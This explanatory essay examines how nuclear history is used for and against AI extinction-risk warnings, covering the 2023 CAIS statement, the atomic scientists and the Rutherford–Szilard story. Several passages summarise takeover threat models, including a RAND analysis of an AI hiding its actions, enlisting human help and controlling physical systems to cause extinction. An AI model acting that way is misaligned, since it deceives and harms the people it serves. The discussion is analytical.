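# How Nuclear History Has Been Used For and Against AI Risk Warnings Since 2023

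## The two sides and the nuclear history they draw on

The history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power is the favourite precedent in the public argument over whether artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, but the two sides draw opposite lessons from it. Safety advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe and that preventing it takes strong measures, treat the atomic bomb as proof that a technology can endanger everyone. Skeptics, who think the warnings are mistaken or greatly exaggerated, treat the eighty years since the bomb was built as proof that predictions of technological doom fail, because the nuclear war that so many people expected never came.

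Bill Gates was already comparing AI to nuclear technology in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The comparison became common after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a magazine founded by veterans of the wartime bomb programme, listed some of the people who made it: the AI scientists who signed a 2023 statement setting the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war; Elon Musk, who called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons; and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who wanted an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, counts more than fifty rival analogies, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and concludes that the nuclear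 one has prevailed over them all.

Skeptics disagree about whether nuclear war was a false alarm. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor places it early in a long series of predicted apocalypses that failed to arrive, with AI as the latest. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also calls AI the latest in a series of false panics. But in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he says that among technological dangers nuclear war "alone posed real existential threat" and became the model for the imaginary dangers that followed.

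### What they disagree about

Safety advocates have two main fears about AI. One is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The other is misuse, such as people using AI to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

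Most people who warn that AI could cause human extinction fear that humans will lose control of it. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would pursue whatever goals its training gave it, and that nobody yet knows how to make those goals reliably match human ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he added, which ranks AI above nuclear weapons. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

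The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but not that they will kill everyone. Even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would need some way of killing every human being, and Marcus says he has never seen a safety advocate give a sophisticated account of how it would do so. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects mainly to who supplies the numbers. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and the public has learned to defer to it. Lewis expects the fear of AI to produce rules that stifle economies and hurt the poor most.

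Nobody can settle by observation whether AI could cause human extinction, because it has not happened and nobody would survive to record it if it did. Both sides therefore draw on nuclear history.

### Eighty years in brief

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly when it tested its own bomb in August 1949. In the 1950s both countries developed hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Most historians think the two countries came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under it, states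 without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise to work towards disarmament. Arsenals kept growing anyway, and *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The Cold War ended between 1989 and 1991, and most of the cuts followed in the next few years. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about a sixth of the peak. About 9,745 of these were available for military use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert.

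That long decline may be ending. The total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they retired earlier. The usable stockpile is growing, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the increase at roughly 130 warheads in a year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In May, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. It is therefore too early to cite the nuclear age as either a success or a failure.

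### Three nuclear dangers

"Nuclear" covers at least three dangers: war between states that have nuclear weapons, the spread of those weapons to other states (proliferation), and accidents at nuclear power plants. Each has its own history, but speakers on both sides shift from one to another.

When people talk about the end of civilisation, they have nuclear war in mind. Lewis thinks a full nuclear exchange a few decades ago would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed whole economies. There has been no nuclear attack in eighty-one years, but nuclear powers have still fought each other. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably had nuclear-related roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. How reassuring the eighty-one years are depends partly on the close calls, the incidents in which nuclear weapons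 might have gone off by mistake or through escalation but did not.

AI may also affect the risk of nuclear war, which is easy to confuse with the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls AI and nuclear war "two existential challenges" that governments can no longer handle separately, mainly because armed forces are building AI into the systems that inform and command nuclear forces. He may well be right that AI makes nuclear war more likely, but this claim about cause and effect would hold even if AI were nothing like nuclear weapons.

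Nuclear weapons have proliferated slowly, from one state in 1945 to nine now. The institutions that people want to copy for AI mostly deal with proliferation, above all the IAEA, which since 1957 has promoted peaceful nuclear technology while checking that states do not divert it to weapons. Their results are mixed. North Korea signed the NPT, left it, and now has around 60 warheads by SIPRI's estimate. American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme had not succeeded by late 2026, according to Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre. This record bears on whether international control can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, but much less on what the nine nuclear states will do with the weapons they already have.

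Nuclear power plants have had disasters, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. A reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, and the direct damage from even the worst of these accidents was regional. Hundreds of reactors have run for decades, so engineers can study failures, near-failures and the effects of rules in a way that nobody can study nuclear wars. Plant safety is therefore the natural source of lessons about regulation and about the harm that excessive fear of a technology can do.

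The three are easily confused, as proposals from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, show. He and his colleagues have called for an international body like the IAEA, whose inspectors look for diversion to weapons. He has also suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the running of American power plants. Both may be good ideas, but neither agency has the job of stopping a war between states that already have the bomb. Anyone who begins with the horror of such a war and ends by proposing a plant regulator has changed the subject. Scholars also draw on different parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found the analogy "not monolithic". Some of the works study the scientists of the 1940s, while others study deterrence, treaties or reactor rules.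 Those that look to reactor rules are the most hopeful.

### Reference classes and base rates

Skeptics who say that predictions of doom always fail are making a statistical argument, though they rarely spell it out. The argument rests on two ideas from forecasting.

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. Twenty households on the street have had their kitchens redone, and fourteen of those jobs ran late. The twenty kitchens are a reference class, the group of past cases used for comparison with the new one. The share that ran late, 70 per cent, is the base rate, and it is a better guide than the builder's confidence. But suppose this builder has done ten kitchens elsewhere and only two ran late. With those ten as the reference class, the base rate is 20 per cent. Both counts are correct, but they lead to opposite predictions about whether the new kitchen will be late.

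The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949. A single event fits into many reference classes, and each yields its own probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes his passage but does not regard the difficulty as a real problem, because it treats probabilities as things people construct. Even on that view, anyone who wants to persuade others with a base rate has to explain why they chose that reference class.

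Forecasters call reasoning from a reference class the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case itself the inside view. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the outside view for projects such as bridges and railways, where planners are habitually too optimistic. It also acknowledges that the method can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes because it relies on precedent. This weakness is minor for railways but serious for AI risk, because human extinction would be such an outcome.

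The base rate for an AI catastrophe depends on the class AI is placed in. Landau-Taylor uses the class of popular predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, which includes nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. Since civilisation is still here, the base rate is zero, though he grants that each prediction still needs judging on its merits. A safety advocate could instead choose the class of technologies with the power to cause an existential catastrophe. On Lewis's account, nuclear weapons are the only member of that class, and their eighty-one years so far provide hardly any base rate. Hatz reports the same worry among historians of the early nuclear age, who call it the n=1 problem because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

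Some safety advocates also give weight to the outside view. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes an inside-view argument, assigning a probability to each of a chain of premises about how AI systems might come to seek power. In 2022 he put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent. He also recorded two outside-view doubts about his own argument and said he had tried, "hazily", to build them into his figures. That seems the right attitude, because a poor record of past prophecies is a reason to demand stronger arguments for the next one but cannot by itself show that it is false.

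### Three questions for any nuclear comparison

An argument from this history is good if its historical claim is true, its conclusion follows from that claim, and no difference between AI and nuclear technology invalidates the comparison.

The first question is worth asking because many half-truths about nuclear history pass for common knowledge. For example, government officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements for the fall in warhead numbers. Kristensen and his co-authors point out that the overwhelming majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, so today's smaller arsenals are poor evidence for the success of today's diplomacy.

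In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, to race to and acquire advanced AI. The Manhattan Project did give the United States the bomb first, but this does not show that a crash programme secures a lasting lead. Soviet spies were inside the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the period Hatz summarises, expects that key ideas would leak from an AI project just as fast, even under equally tight security, and that rivals would stay close behind.

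Most critics of the comparison start with the third question. AI is software, so it copies easily and leaves little physical material to inspect. Private companies build it, whereas governments built the bomb, and it has uses in every part of the economy. Gibbons cites two experts who observe that releasing a powerful, improvable capability to the general public has no nuclear parallel. A warhead also has no goals, so the fear of losing control to the machine itself has no close nuclear counterpart.

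These differences weaken some arguments more than others. Hatz's main finding is that many uses of nuclear history require little similarity between the two technologies. For instance, a failed policy can serve as a warning, and people can also learn from seeing why a successful one would not work for AI. Someone who wants inspectors to track AI chips the way they track uranium needs AI to resemble uranium, but someone who cites the bomb only to show that humans can invent something that threatens them all does not.

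## The 2023 statement that set AI beside nuclear war

Probably the best-known comparison of AI with nuclear war is the one-sentence extinction statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research on the neural networks behind modern AI. Neither Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta at the time, nor any Meta executive had signed when the statement came out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors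 who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories.

In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They write that they wanted to show experts who took those risks seriously how many others did too. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their fears only in private. The launch post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, adds the hope of moving extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

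The statement is short because a longer open letter had put people off. In March 2023 more than 1,000 people signed that letter, which called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, but few of them came from the leading AI companies. Hinton refused to sign it because he thought China would carry on if America stopped. Hendrycks told Roose that he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", since people who shared the general worry disagreed about the details. The people who signed Hendrycks's statement did not ask any government to do anything in particular.

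### The wording and the headlines

The statement is about priorities, and how high a priority a danger deserves depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how much anyone can do about it. A person could sign while thinking an AI catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war but much worse, or more likely but harder to prevent. The word "alongside" doesn't imply that the dangers are equal, just as a city can make flooding a priority alongside fire without believing that floods kill as many people. The signatories do commit themselves to one factual claim, that AI poses a risk of extinction large enough to deserve the world's attention.

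The Center's press release went further, with the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The scientists had signed no such claim about the size of the risk. Journalists then strengthened the wording again. Roose stayed fairly close to the original, writing that the signatories wanted people to consider AI a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". In *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, published in Fortune, Bove (2023) wrote of "threats to humanity's survival on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". CNN (2023) opened its report with the words "Human extinction" and told readers to think about that for a second.

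Many critics therefore replied to a claim that the signatories had never made. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) is an example, but it also quotes Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who disputed the statement itself. She said the idea that AI poses a risk of extinction "is BS", and that global warming and nuclear weapons were the "real, existing risks".

### Could nuclear war cause human extinction?

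Nuclear war could kill billions of people, but most experts doubt that it could kill everyone. The main danger beyond the blasts and fallout is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, dims the sun for years and ruins harvests. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States. Climate modellers dispute such figures, and another team expects the fires to send up much less soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, which helped to shape American nuclear strategy, similarly argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would probably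 survive even if all the world's warheads went off, because humans are so numerous and spread out. James Lewis considers nuclear war an existential threat, but the threat he describes also falls well short of extinction. A commission of the medical journal The Lancet takes the possibility of extinction more seriously. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission examined 17 threats and found "extinction potential" before 2100 in only two, both at low probability: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious use of AI.

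If the majority is right that nuclear war would cause mass death but not extinction, "on par" in the extinction statement understates how bad the AI outcome would be. But the evidence is much stronger for nuclear war. Nuclear weapons exist, physicists understand them, and two have destroyed cities. The case for extinction by AI rests on argument and expert judgement. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad. Hardly anyone who has estimated both risks thinks they are the same size. Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at one in ten, about a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that such numbers involve some guesswork, and other experts consider extinction from AI highly unlikely.

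The Lancet commission comes closest to an independent ranking of AI and nuclear war together, but it considered people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, so its finding does not support the fear that humans will lose control of AI. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) leaves both nuclear war and the low probability out of this version of the headline, which suggests that headline writing has not changed much since 2023.

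### Was nuclear war ever a global priority?

Hendrycks said in the press release that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI needed the same level of effort. He has a good case if the measure is diplomatic attention. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow opened a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The NPT and a series of agreements on missiles and warheads followed, and presidents negotiated some of them in person.

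Judged by spending, building nuclear weapons took priority over controlling them. The United States alone spent trillions of dollars on its nuclear forces, and no government spent anything comparable on arms control. The world's stockpile peaked eighteen years after the NPT opened for signature. If weapons spending counts as effort to prevent war, because the weapons made any attack suicidal, then "the same level of effort" for AI would mean building much more of it, which is not what Hendrycks wanted. A better benchmark would be the years when the American and Soviet governments negotiated hardest, though even then they treated nuclear war as a danger to manage while they prepared for it.

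### The atomic scientists and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The Center presented its statement as a successor to nuclear scientists' warnings. Its press release quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Hendrycks said people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had "before the creation of the atomic bomb". The scientists did have those conversations, but mostly in secret and too late. In June 1945, five weeks before the first test, a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land instead, but this did not change the decision. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who did not see it before the bombing.

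The public campaign began after Hiroshima. In the autumn of 1945 scientists from the bomb laboratories went to Washington to fight a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic research. They founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the organisation that became the Federation of American Scientists. They won that fight when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. They also wanted international control of atomic energy, which required the United States and its rival, the Soviet Union, to agree. The United States took a plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected its terms and the talks had stalled by the end of the year.

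The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted the 1955 manifesto after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Albert Einstein signed it a few days before he died, and Russell published it that July with eleven signatures, most of them from Nobel laureates. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race because radioactive fallout would spread far beyond the targets. Its signatories asked governments to renounce war altogether and considered a ban on nuclear weapons only a first step.

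No government renounced war, and the world's stockpile grew more than twentyfold over the next three decades. But the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for private talks. These talks contributed to the test ban of 1963. Joseph Rotblat, the youngest of the eleven signatories, shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995.

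Compared with these campaigns, the 2023 signatories asked for very little, and they may have got it. Five months after their statement, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The statement was only one of many influences on that meeting, and recognising a danger does not commit anyone to act on it. More specific demands have followed, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence, reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If 1946 is a guide, such a demand will do better in Congress than in negotiations between the United States and China.

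The older movement against nuclear weapons has also taken up AI. In July 2026 more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes it as a call to disarm both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), on AI and global security, comes from a programme that also works on nuclear war and pandemics.

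### Builders who warn

People find these warnings striking because some come from people who built the technology. Szilard helped persuade the American government to begin work on the bomb, then tried to stop it from bombing Japanese cities without warning. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of systems like those he had helped design. Jacob Coxon did much the same when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026, and his post drew more than 110 million views.

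The company heads who signed in 2023 have no real counterpart in 1945. The atomic scientists worked for a government that decided how to use the bomb, and they could only object, whereas Altman, Hassabis and Amodei decide what their own companies build. An equivalent would be General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, signing Szilard's petition and then continuing to build the bomb. Axios compares the situation to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

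Those who keep building AI usually answer that somebody else will build it if they don't. Szilard reasoned the same way in 1939, when he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Rotblat then left Los Alamos, and he is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. The others stayed, though they had joined to beat Germany to the bomb. This is a more worrying precedent for AI than anything in the press release, because it suggests that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone.

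### The objections of 2023

Many critics saw the statement as marketing. Brian Merchant, a columnist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), had already argued that talk of AI's terrifying power helps someone in Altman's position sell it. OpenAI hoped to make its money from large companies, and companies that expect an upheaval will pay to benefit from it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz thought AI executives might instead be following social media firms, which had asked for regulation and then helped to write it. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested the statement was more of the same hype.

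Hendrycks said that executives had worried in private, which partly answers the charge that the statement was marketing, but outsiders couldn't check his account. The list of signatories is a better answer, because Hinton had just quit his job, Bengio was a university professor, and many others had no product to sell. Marketing doesn't explain why the academics signed. It could explain why an executive did, but a warning made out of self-interest can still be true.

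The charge of fear marketing returned in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted in support of Coxon a few weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Some people thought the post was calculated marketing, and others thought it was a blunder. If it was marketing, the public has not responded well. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* notes that those leaders seem baffled when people take them at their word. Merchant, however, was writing about corporate customers, who may react differently from voters.

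Other critics objected that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, said the signatories would never sign a similar document about the damage their own companies were causing. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch made a similar complaint about the executives. In its press release, the Center had called it "crucial" to address present harms as well, and Hendrycks pointed out there that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19. A government can regulate biased software and prepare for a catastrophe at the same time, but the press release does not answer Torres's objection about what the signatories would be willing to sign.

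Roose raised the most serious objection almost in passing, noting that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining how" AI would cause such disruption. The Center described eight kinds of risk elsewhere, from AI-designed chemical weapons to machines that escape human control. Hendrycks deliberately left these risks out of the statement so that people who feared different things could all sign it, but this also made the statement impossible to test.

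The nuclear precedent helps the signatories a little here. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 did explain how hydrogen bombs might kill everyone, but its explanation has not held up well. Few experts now think that fallout could do it, and scientists did not propose nuclear winter until the early 1980s. The manifesto was right about the scale of the danger but partly wrong about the mechanism. It could get the details wrong and still be believed because everyone had seen the weapon explode. AI safety advocates have no such demonstration, so they need to be more explicit about the mechanism.

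Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND later tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked at nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. They ruled out nuclear weapons. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but they thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone if AI could also reach the communities that shut themselves off. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while hiding its actions, and keep going without people. They thought this would be immensely difficult but not absurd.

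The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could take its time killing any survivors. This fairly answers the point about isolated communities, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is what most skeptics doubt. Of the two dangers named in the statement, the RAND work makes pandemics the closer comparison, although the Center's headline mentioned only nuclear war.

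### What the public thinks

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the exact sentence to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023. After adjusting the results to match the whole adult population, it estimated that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. When the question was whether people supported the statement, 58 per cent did and 22 per cent opposed it.

People could agree with the statement without thinking extinction was likely. When the same respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26 per cent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled that average up. Half the population would answer about 15 per cent or less, and the most common answer was around 1 per cent. About 68 per cent worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. The wording of the question also matters. In an earlier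 survey that offered verbal options instead of percentages, 66 per cent called extinction by AI "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may not back policies that would make AI as high a priority as nuclear weapons.

People who disagreed with the statement most often cited other priorities, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The next most common reason, given by 23.4 per cent, was that AI would not cause extinction. Other polling reported by Rethink Priorities suggests that the public worries much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. A majority can therefore endorse a statement that sets AI beside nuclear war and still worry far more about nuclear war.

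Polls in autumn 2026 found high concern about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and apparently about the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". Seeing a moderate risk that humanity could end is different from fearing it, so the headline figure needs some care. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival.

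These figures cannot show a trend since 2023, because the questions differ. They do cast some doubt on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argued that warning people directly about extinction would not build a public movement, and cited the 2023 statement as an example of the effort already made. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience within days, but that does not mean it has built a movement. Another Quinnipiac result better fits the paper's case for emphasising concrete dangers. It found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

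## Two stories from early nuclear physics: Rutherford's dismissal and the fear of igniting the air

Safety advocates also draw on two episodes from the physics that led to the atomic bomb. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the prospect of atomic energy just before a younger physicist worked out in principle how to release it. Nine years later, physicists planning the bomb stopped to check whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Advocates use Rutherford's mistake against people who are sure AI poses no danger, and they cite the ignition check as an example for AI companies to follow.

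### What Rutherford dismissed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has told the Rutherford story for more than a decade. In his version, Rutherford said on 11 September 1933 that looking for power in the atom was "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell used the story in 2014 to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought the AI that people feared was centuries away. He replied that somebody can see how to do something within hours of an expert calling it impossible.

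Rutherford did say "moonshine" at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester, but accounts differ about the rest of the sentence. The Times report, reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), has him applying the word to anyone seeking a source of power "in the transformation of the atoms". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a more careful version, in which he speaks only of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

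Rutherford was right on the careful version of his claim. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his Cambridge laboratory, had fired protons at lithium with a machine. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus split it in two and released about 17 million electron volts, far more energy than the proton carried. Newspapers promised an end to manual labour. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the experimenter uses roughly six million times as much energy as the collisions release. *Advent calendar #23* compares the method to making antimatter in a particle accelerator and burning it as fuel.

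Rutherford's remark did not cover neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in the same laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. In January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could produce them in quantity without using much energy. A chain reaction does this, because each nucleus that splits supplies neutrons to split others.

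He may also have been less dismissive in private. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues are not sure whether this was foresight or idle chatter. *Advent calendar #23* summarises the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose, to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. If Jenkin is right, the story gives even less reason to trust experts than Russell's version does, because Rutherford would have been reassuring the public about something he feared himself.

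### What Szilard had and what he lacked

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech, which irritated him. He later recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that if an element absorbed one neutron and gave out two, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going. One split would lead to two, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings, the number of splits in a single step would exceed the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

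The historian Richard Rhodes dates the moment to 12 September, the day The Times printed its report. Historians dispute that date, which depends on Szilard's memory. According to Adams in *Anniversary*, the written record begins six months later, with Szilard's patent application of 12 March 1934.

Szilard did not know of any element that behaved as he needed. The patent mostly describes a chain in which carbon and beryllium exchange neutrons, partly through a two-neutron particle that nobody had observed. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction absorbs energy instead of releasing it. The Nuclear Museum accepts that parts of the patent were wrong. In an interview for Web of Stories, a fellow physicist remembered that Szilard tested beryllium and found it didn't work. An official who read the patent in 1934 could reasonably have taken its author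 for a crank, though few people could read it because Szilard asked the British authorities to keep it secret.

In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split, and calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts. Szilard had given up on his patent by then, but a note in his *Reminiscences* describes a telegram of 26 January 1939 in which he cancelled his letter of the previous month and reinstated the patent. He later helped build the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

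So "within a day" is true, at most, of the idea of a chain reaction. Scientists discovered uranium fission five years after Rutherford's remark and built the first reactor nine years after it. Rutherford was also not discussing chain reactions, so he did not call them impossible.

Experts also disagreed more than the story implies. When the Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's remark, three agreed with him, but Ernest Lawrence, who had invented a rival accelerator, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that anyone who found a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons would be "all set". Niels Bohr would be a better example for Russell's argument. In January 1936, when the neutron was well known and physicists were already using slow neutrons, Bohr said that the more they learned about nuclear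 reactions, the more distant the goal of using their energy seemed. Hahn and Strassmann made their discovery less than three years later.

### What one mistaken expert proves

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, complained about skeptics who name one past panic that came to nothing and conclude that AI is safe. But he noticed that a hostile reader could treat Russell's argument from the Rutherford story, which he had liked, in the same way and summarise it as saying that superintelligence must be possible because one supposedly impossible thing turned out to be possible.

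Alexander tried to rescue the argument from this story and largely failed. One counterexample does refute a person who is absolutely certain, but few people claim to be. One lottery winner also gives nobody else a reason to be less certain about their own chance of winning. Perhaps the story works by reminding listeners of many other failed dismissals, but then somebody has to show that these outnumber correct dismissals, such as physicists' rejection of perpetual motion machines. Alexander doubts that anyone has counted. Russell had offered one member of a reference class, which is not enough for a base rate. But he had not relied on the story that heavily, and said in 2014 that none of this proved AI would end the world.

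The story is still useful for judging dismissals. Rutherford had done the calculations for one method, and his conclusion held for that method. Similarly, someone who argues today that language models can never become superintelligent may be right about language models, but that argument doesn't cover the kinds of AI that come after them.

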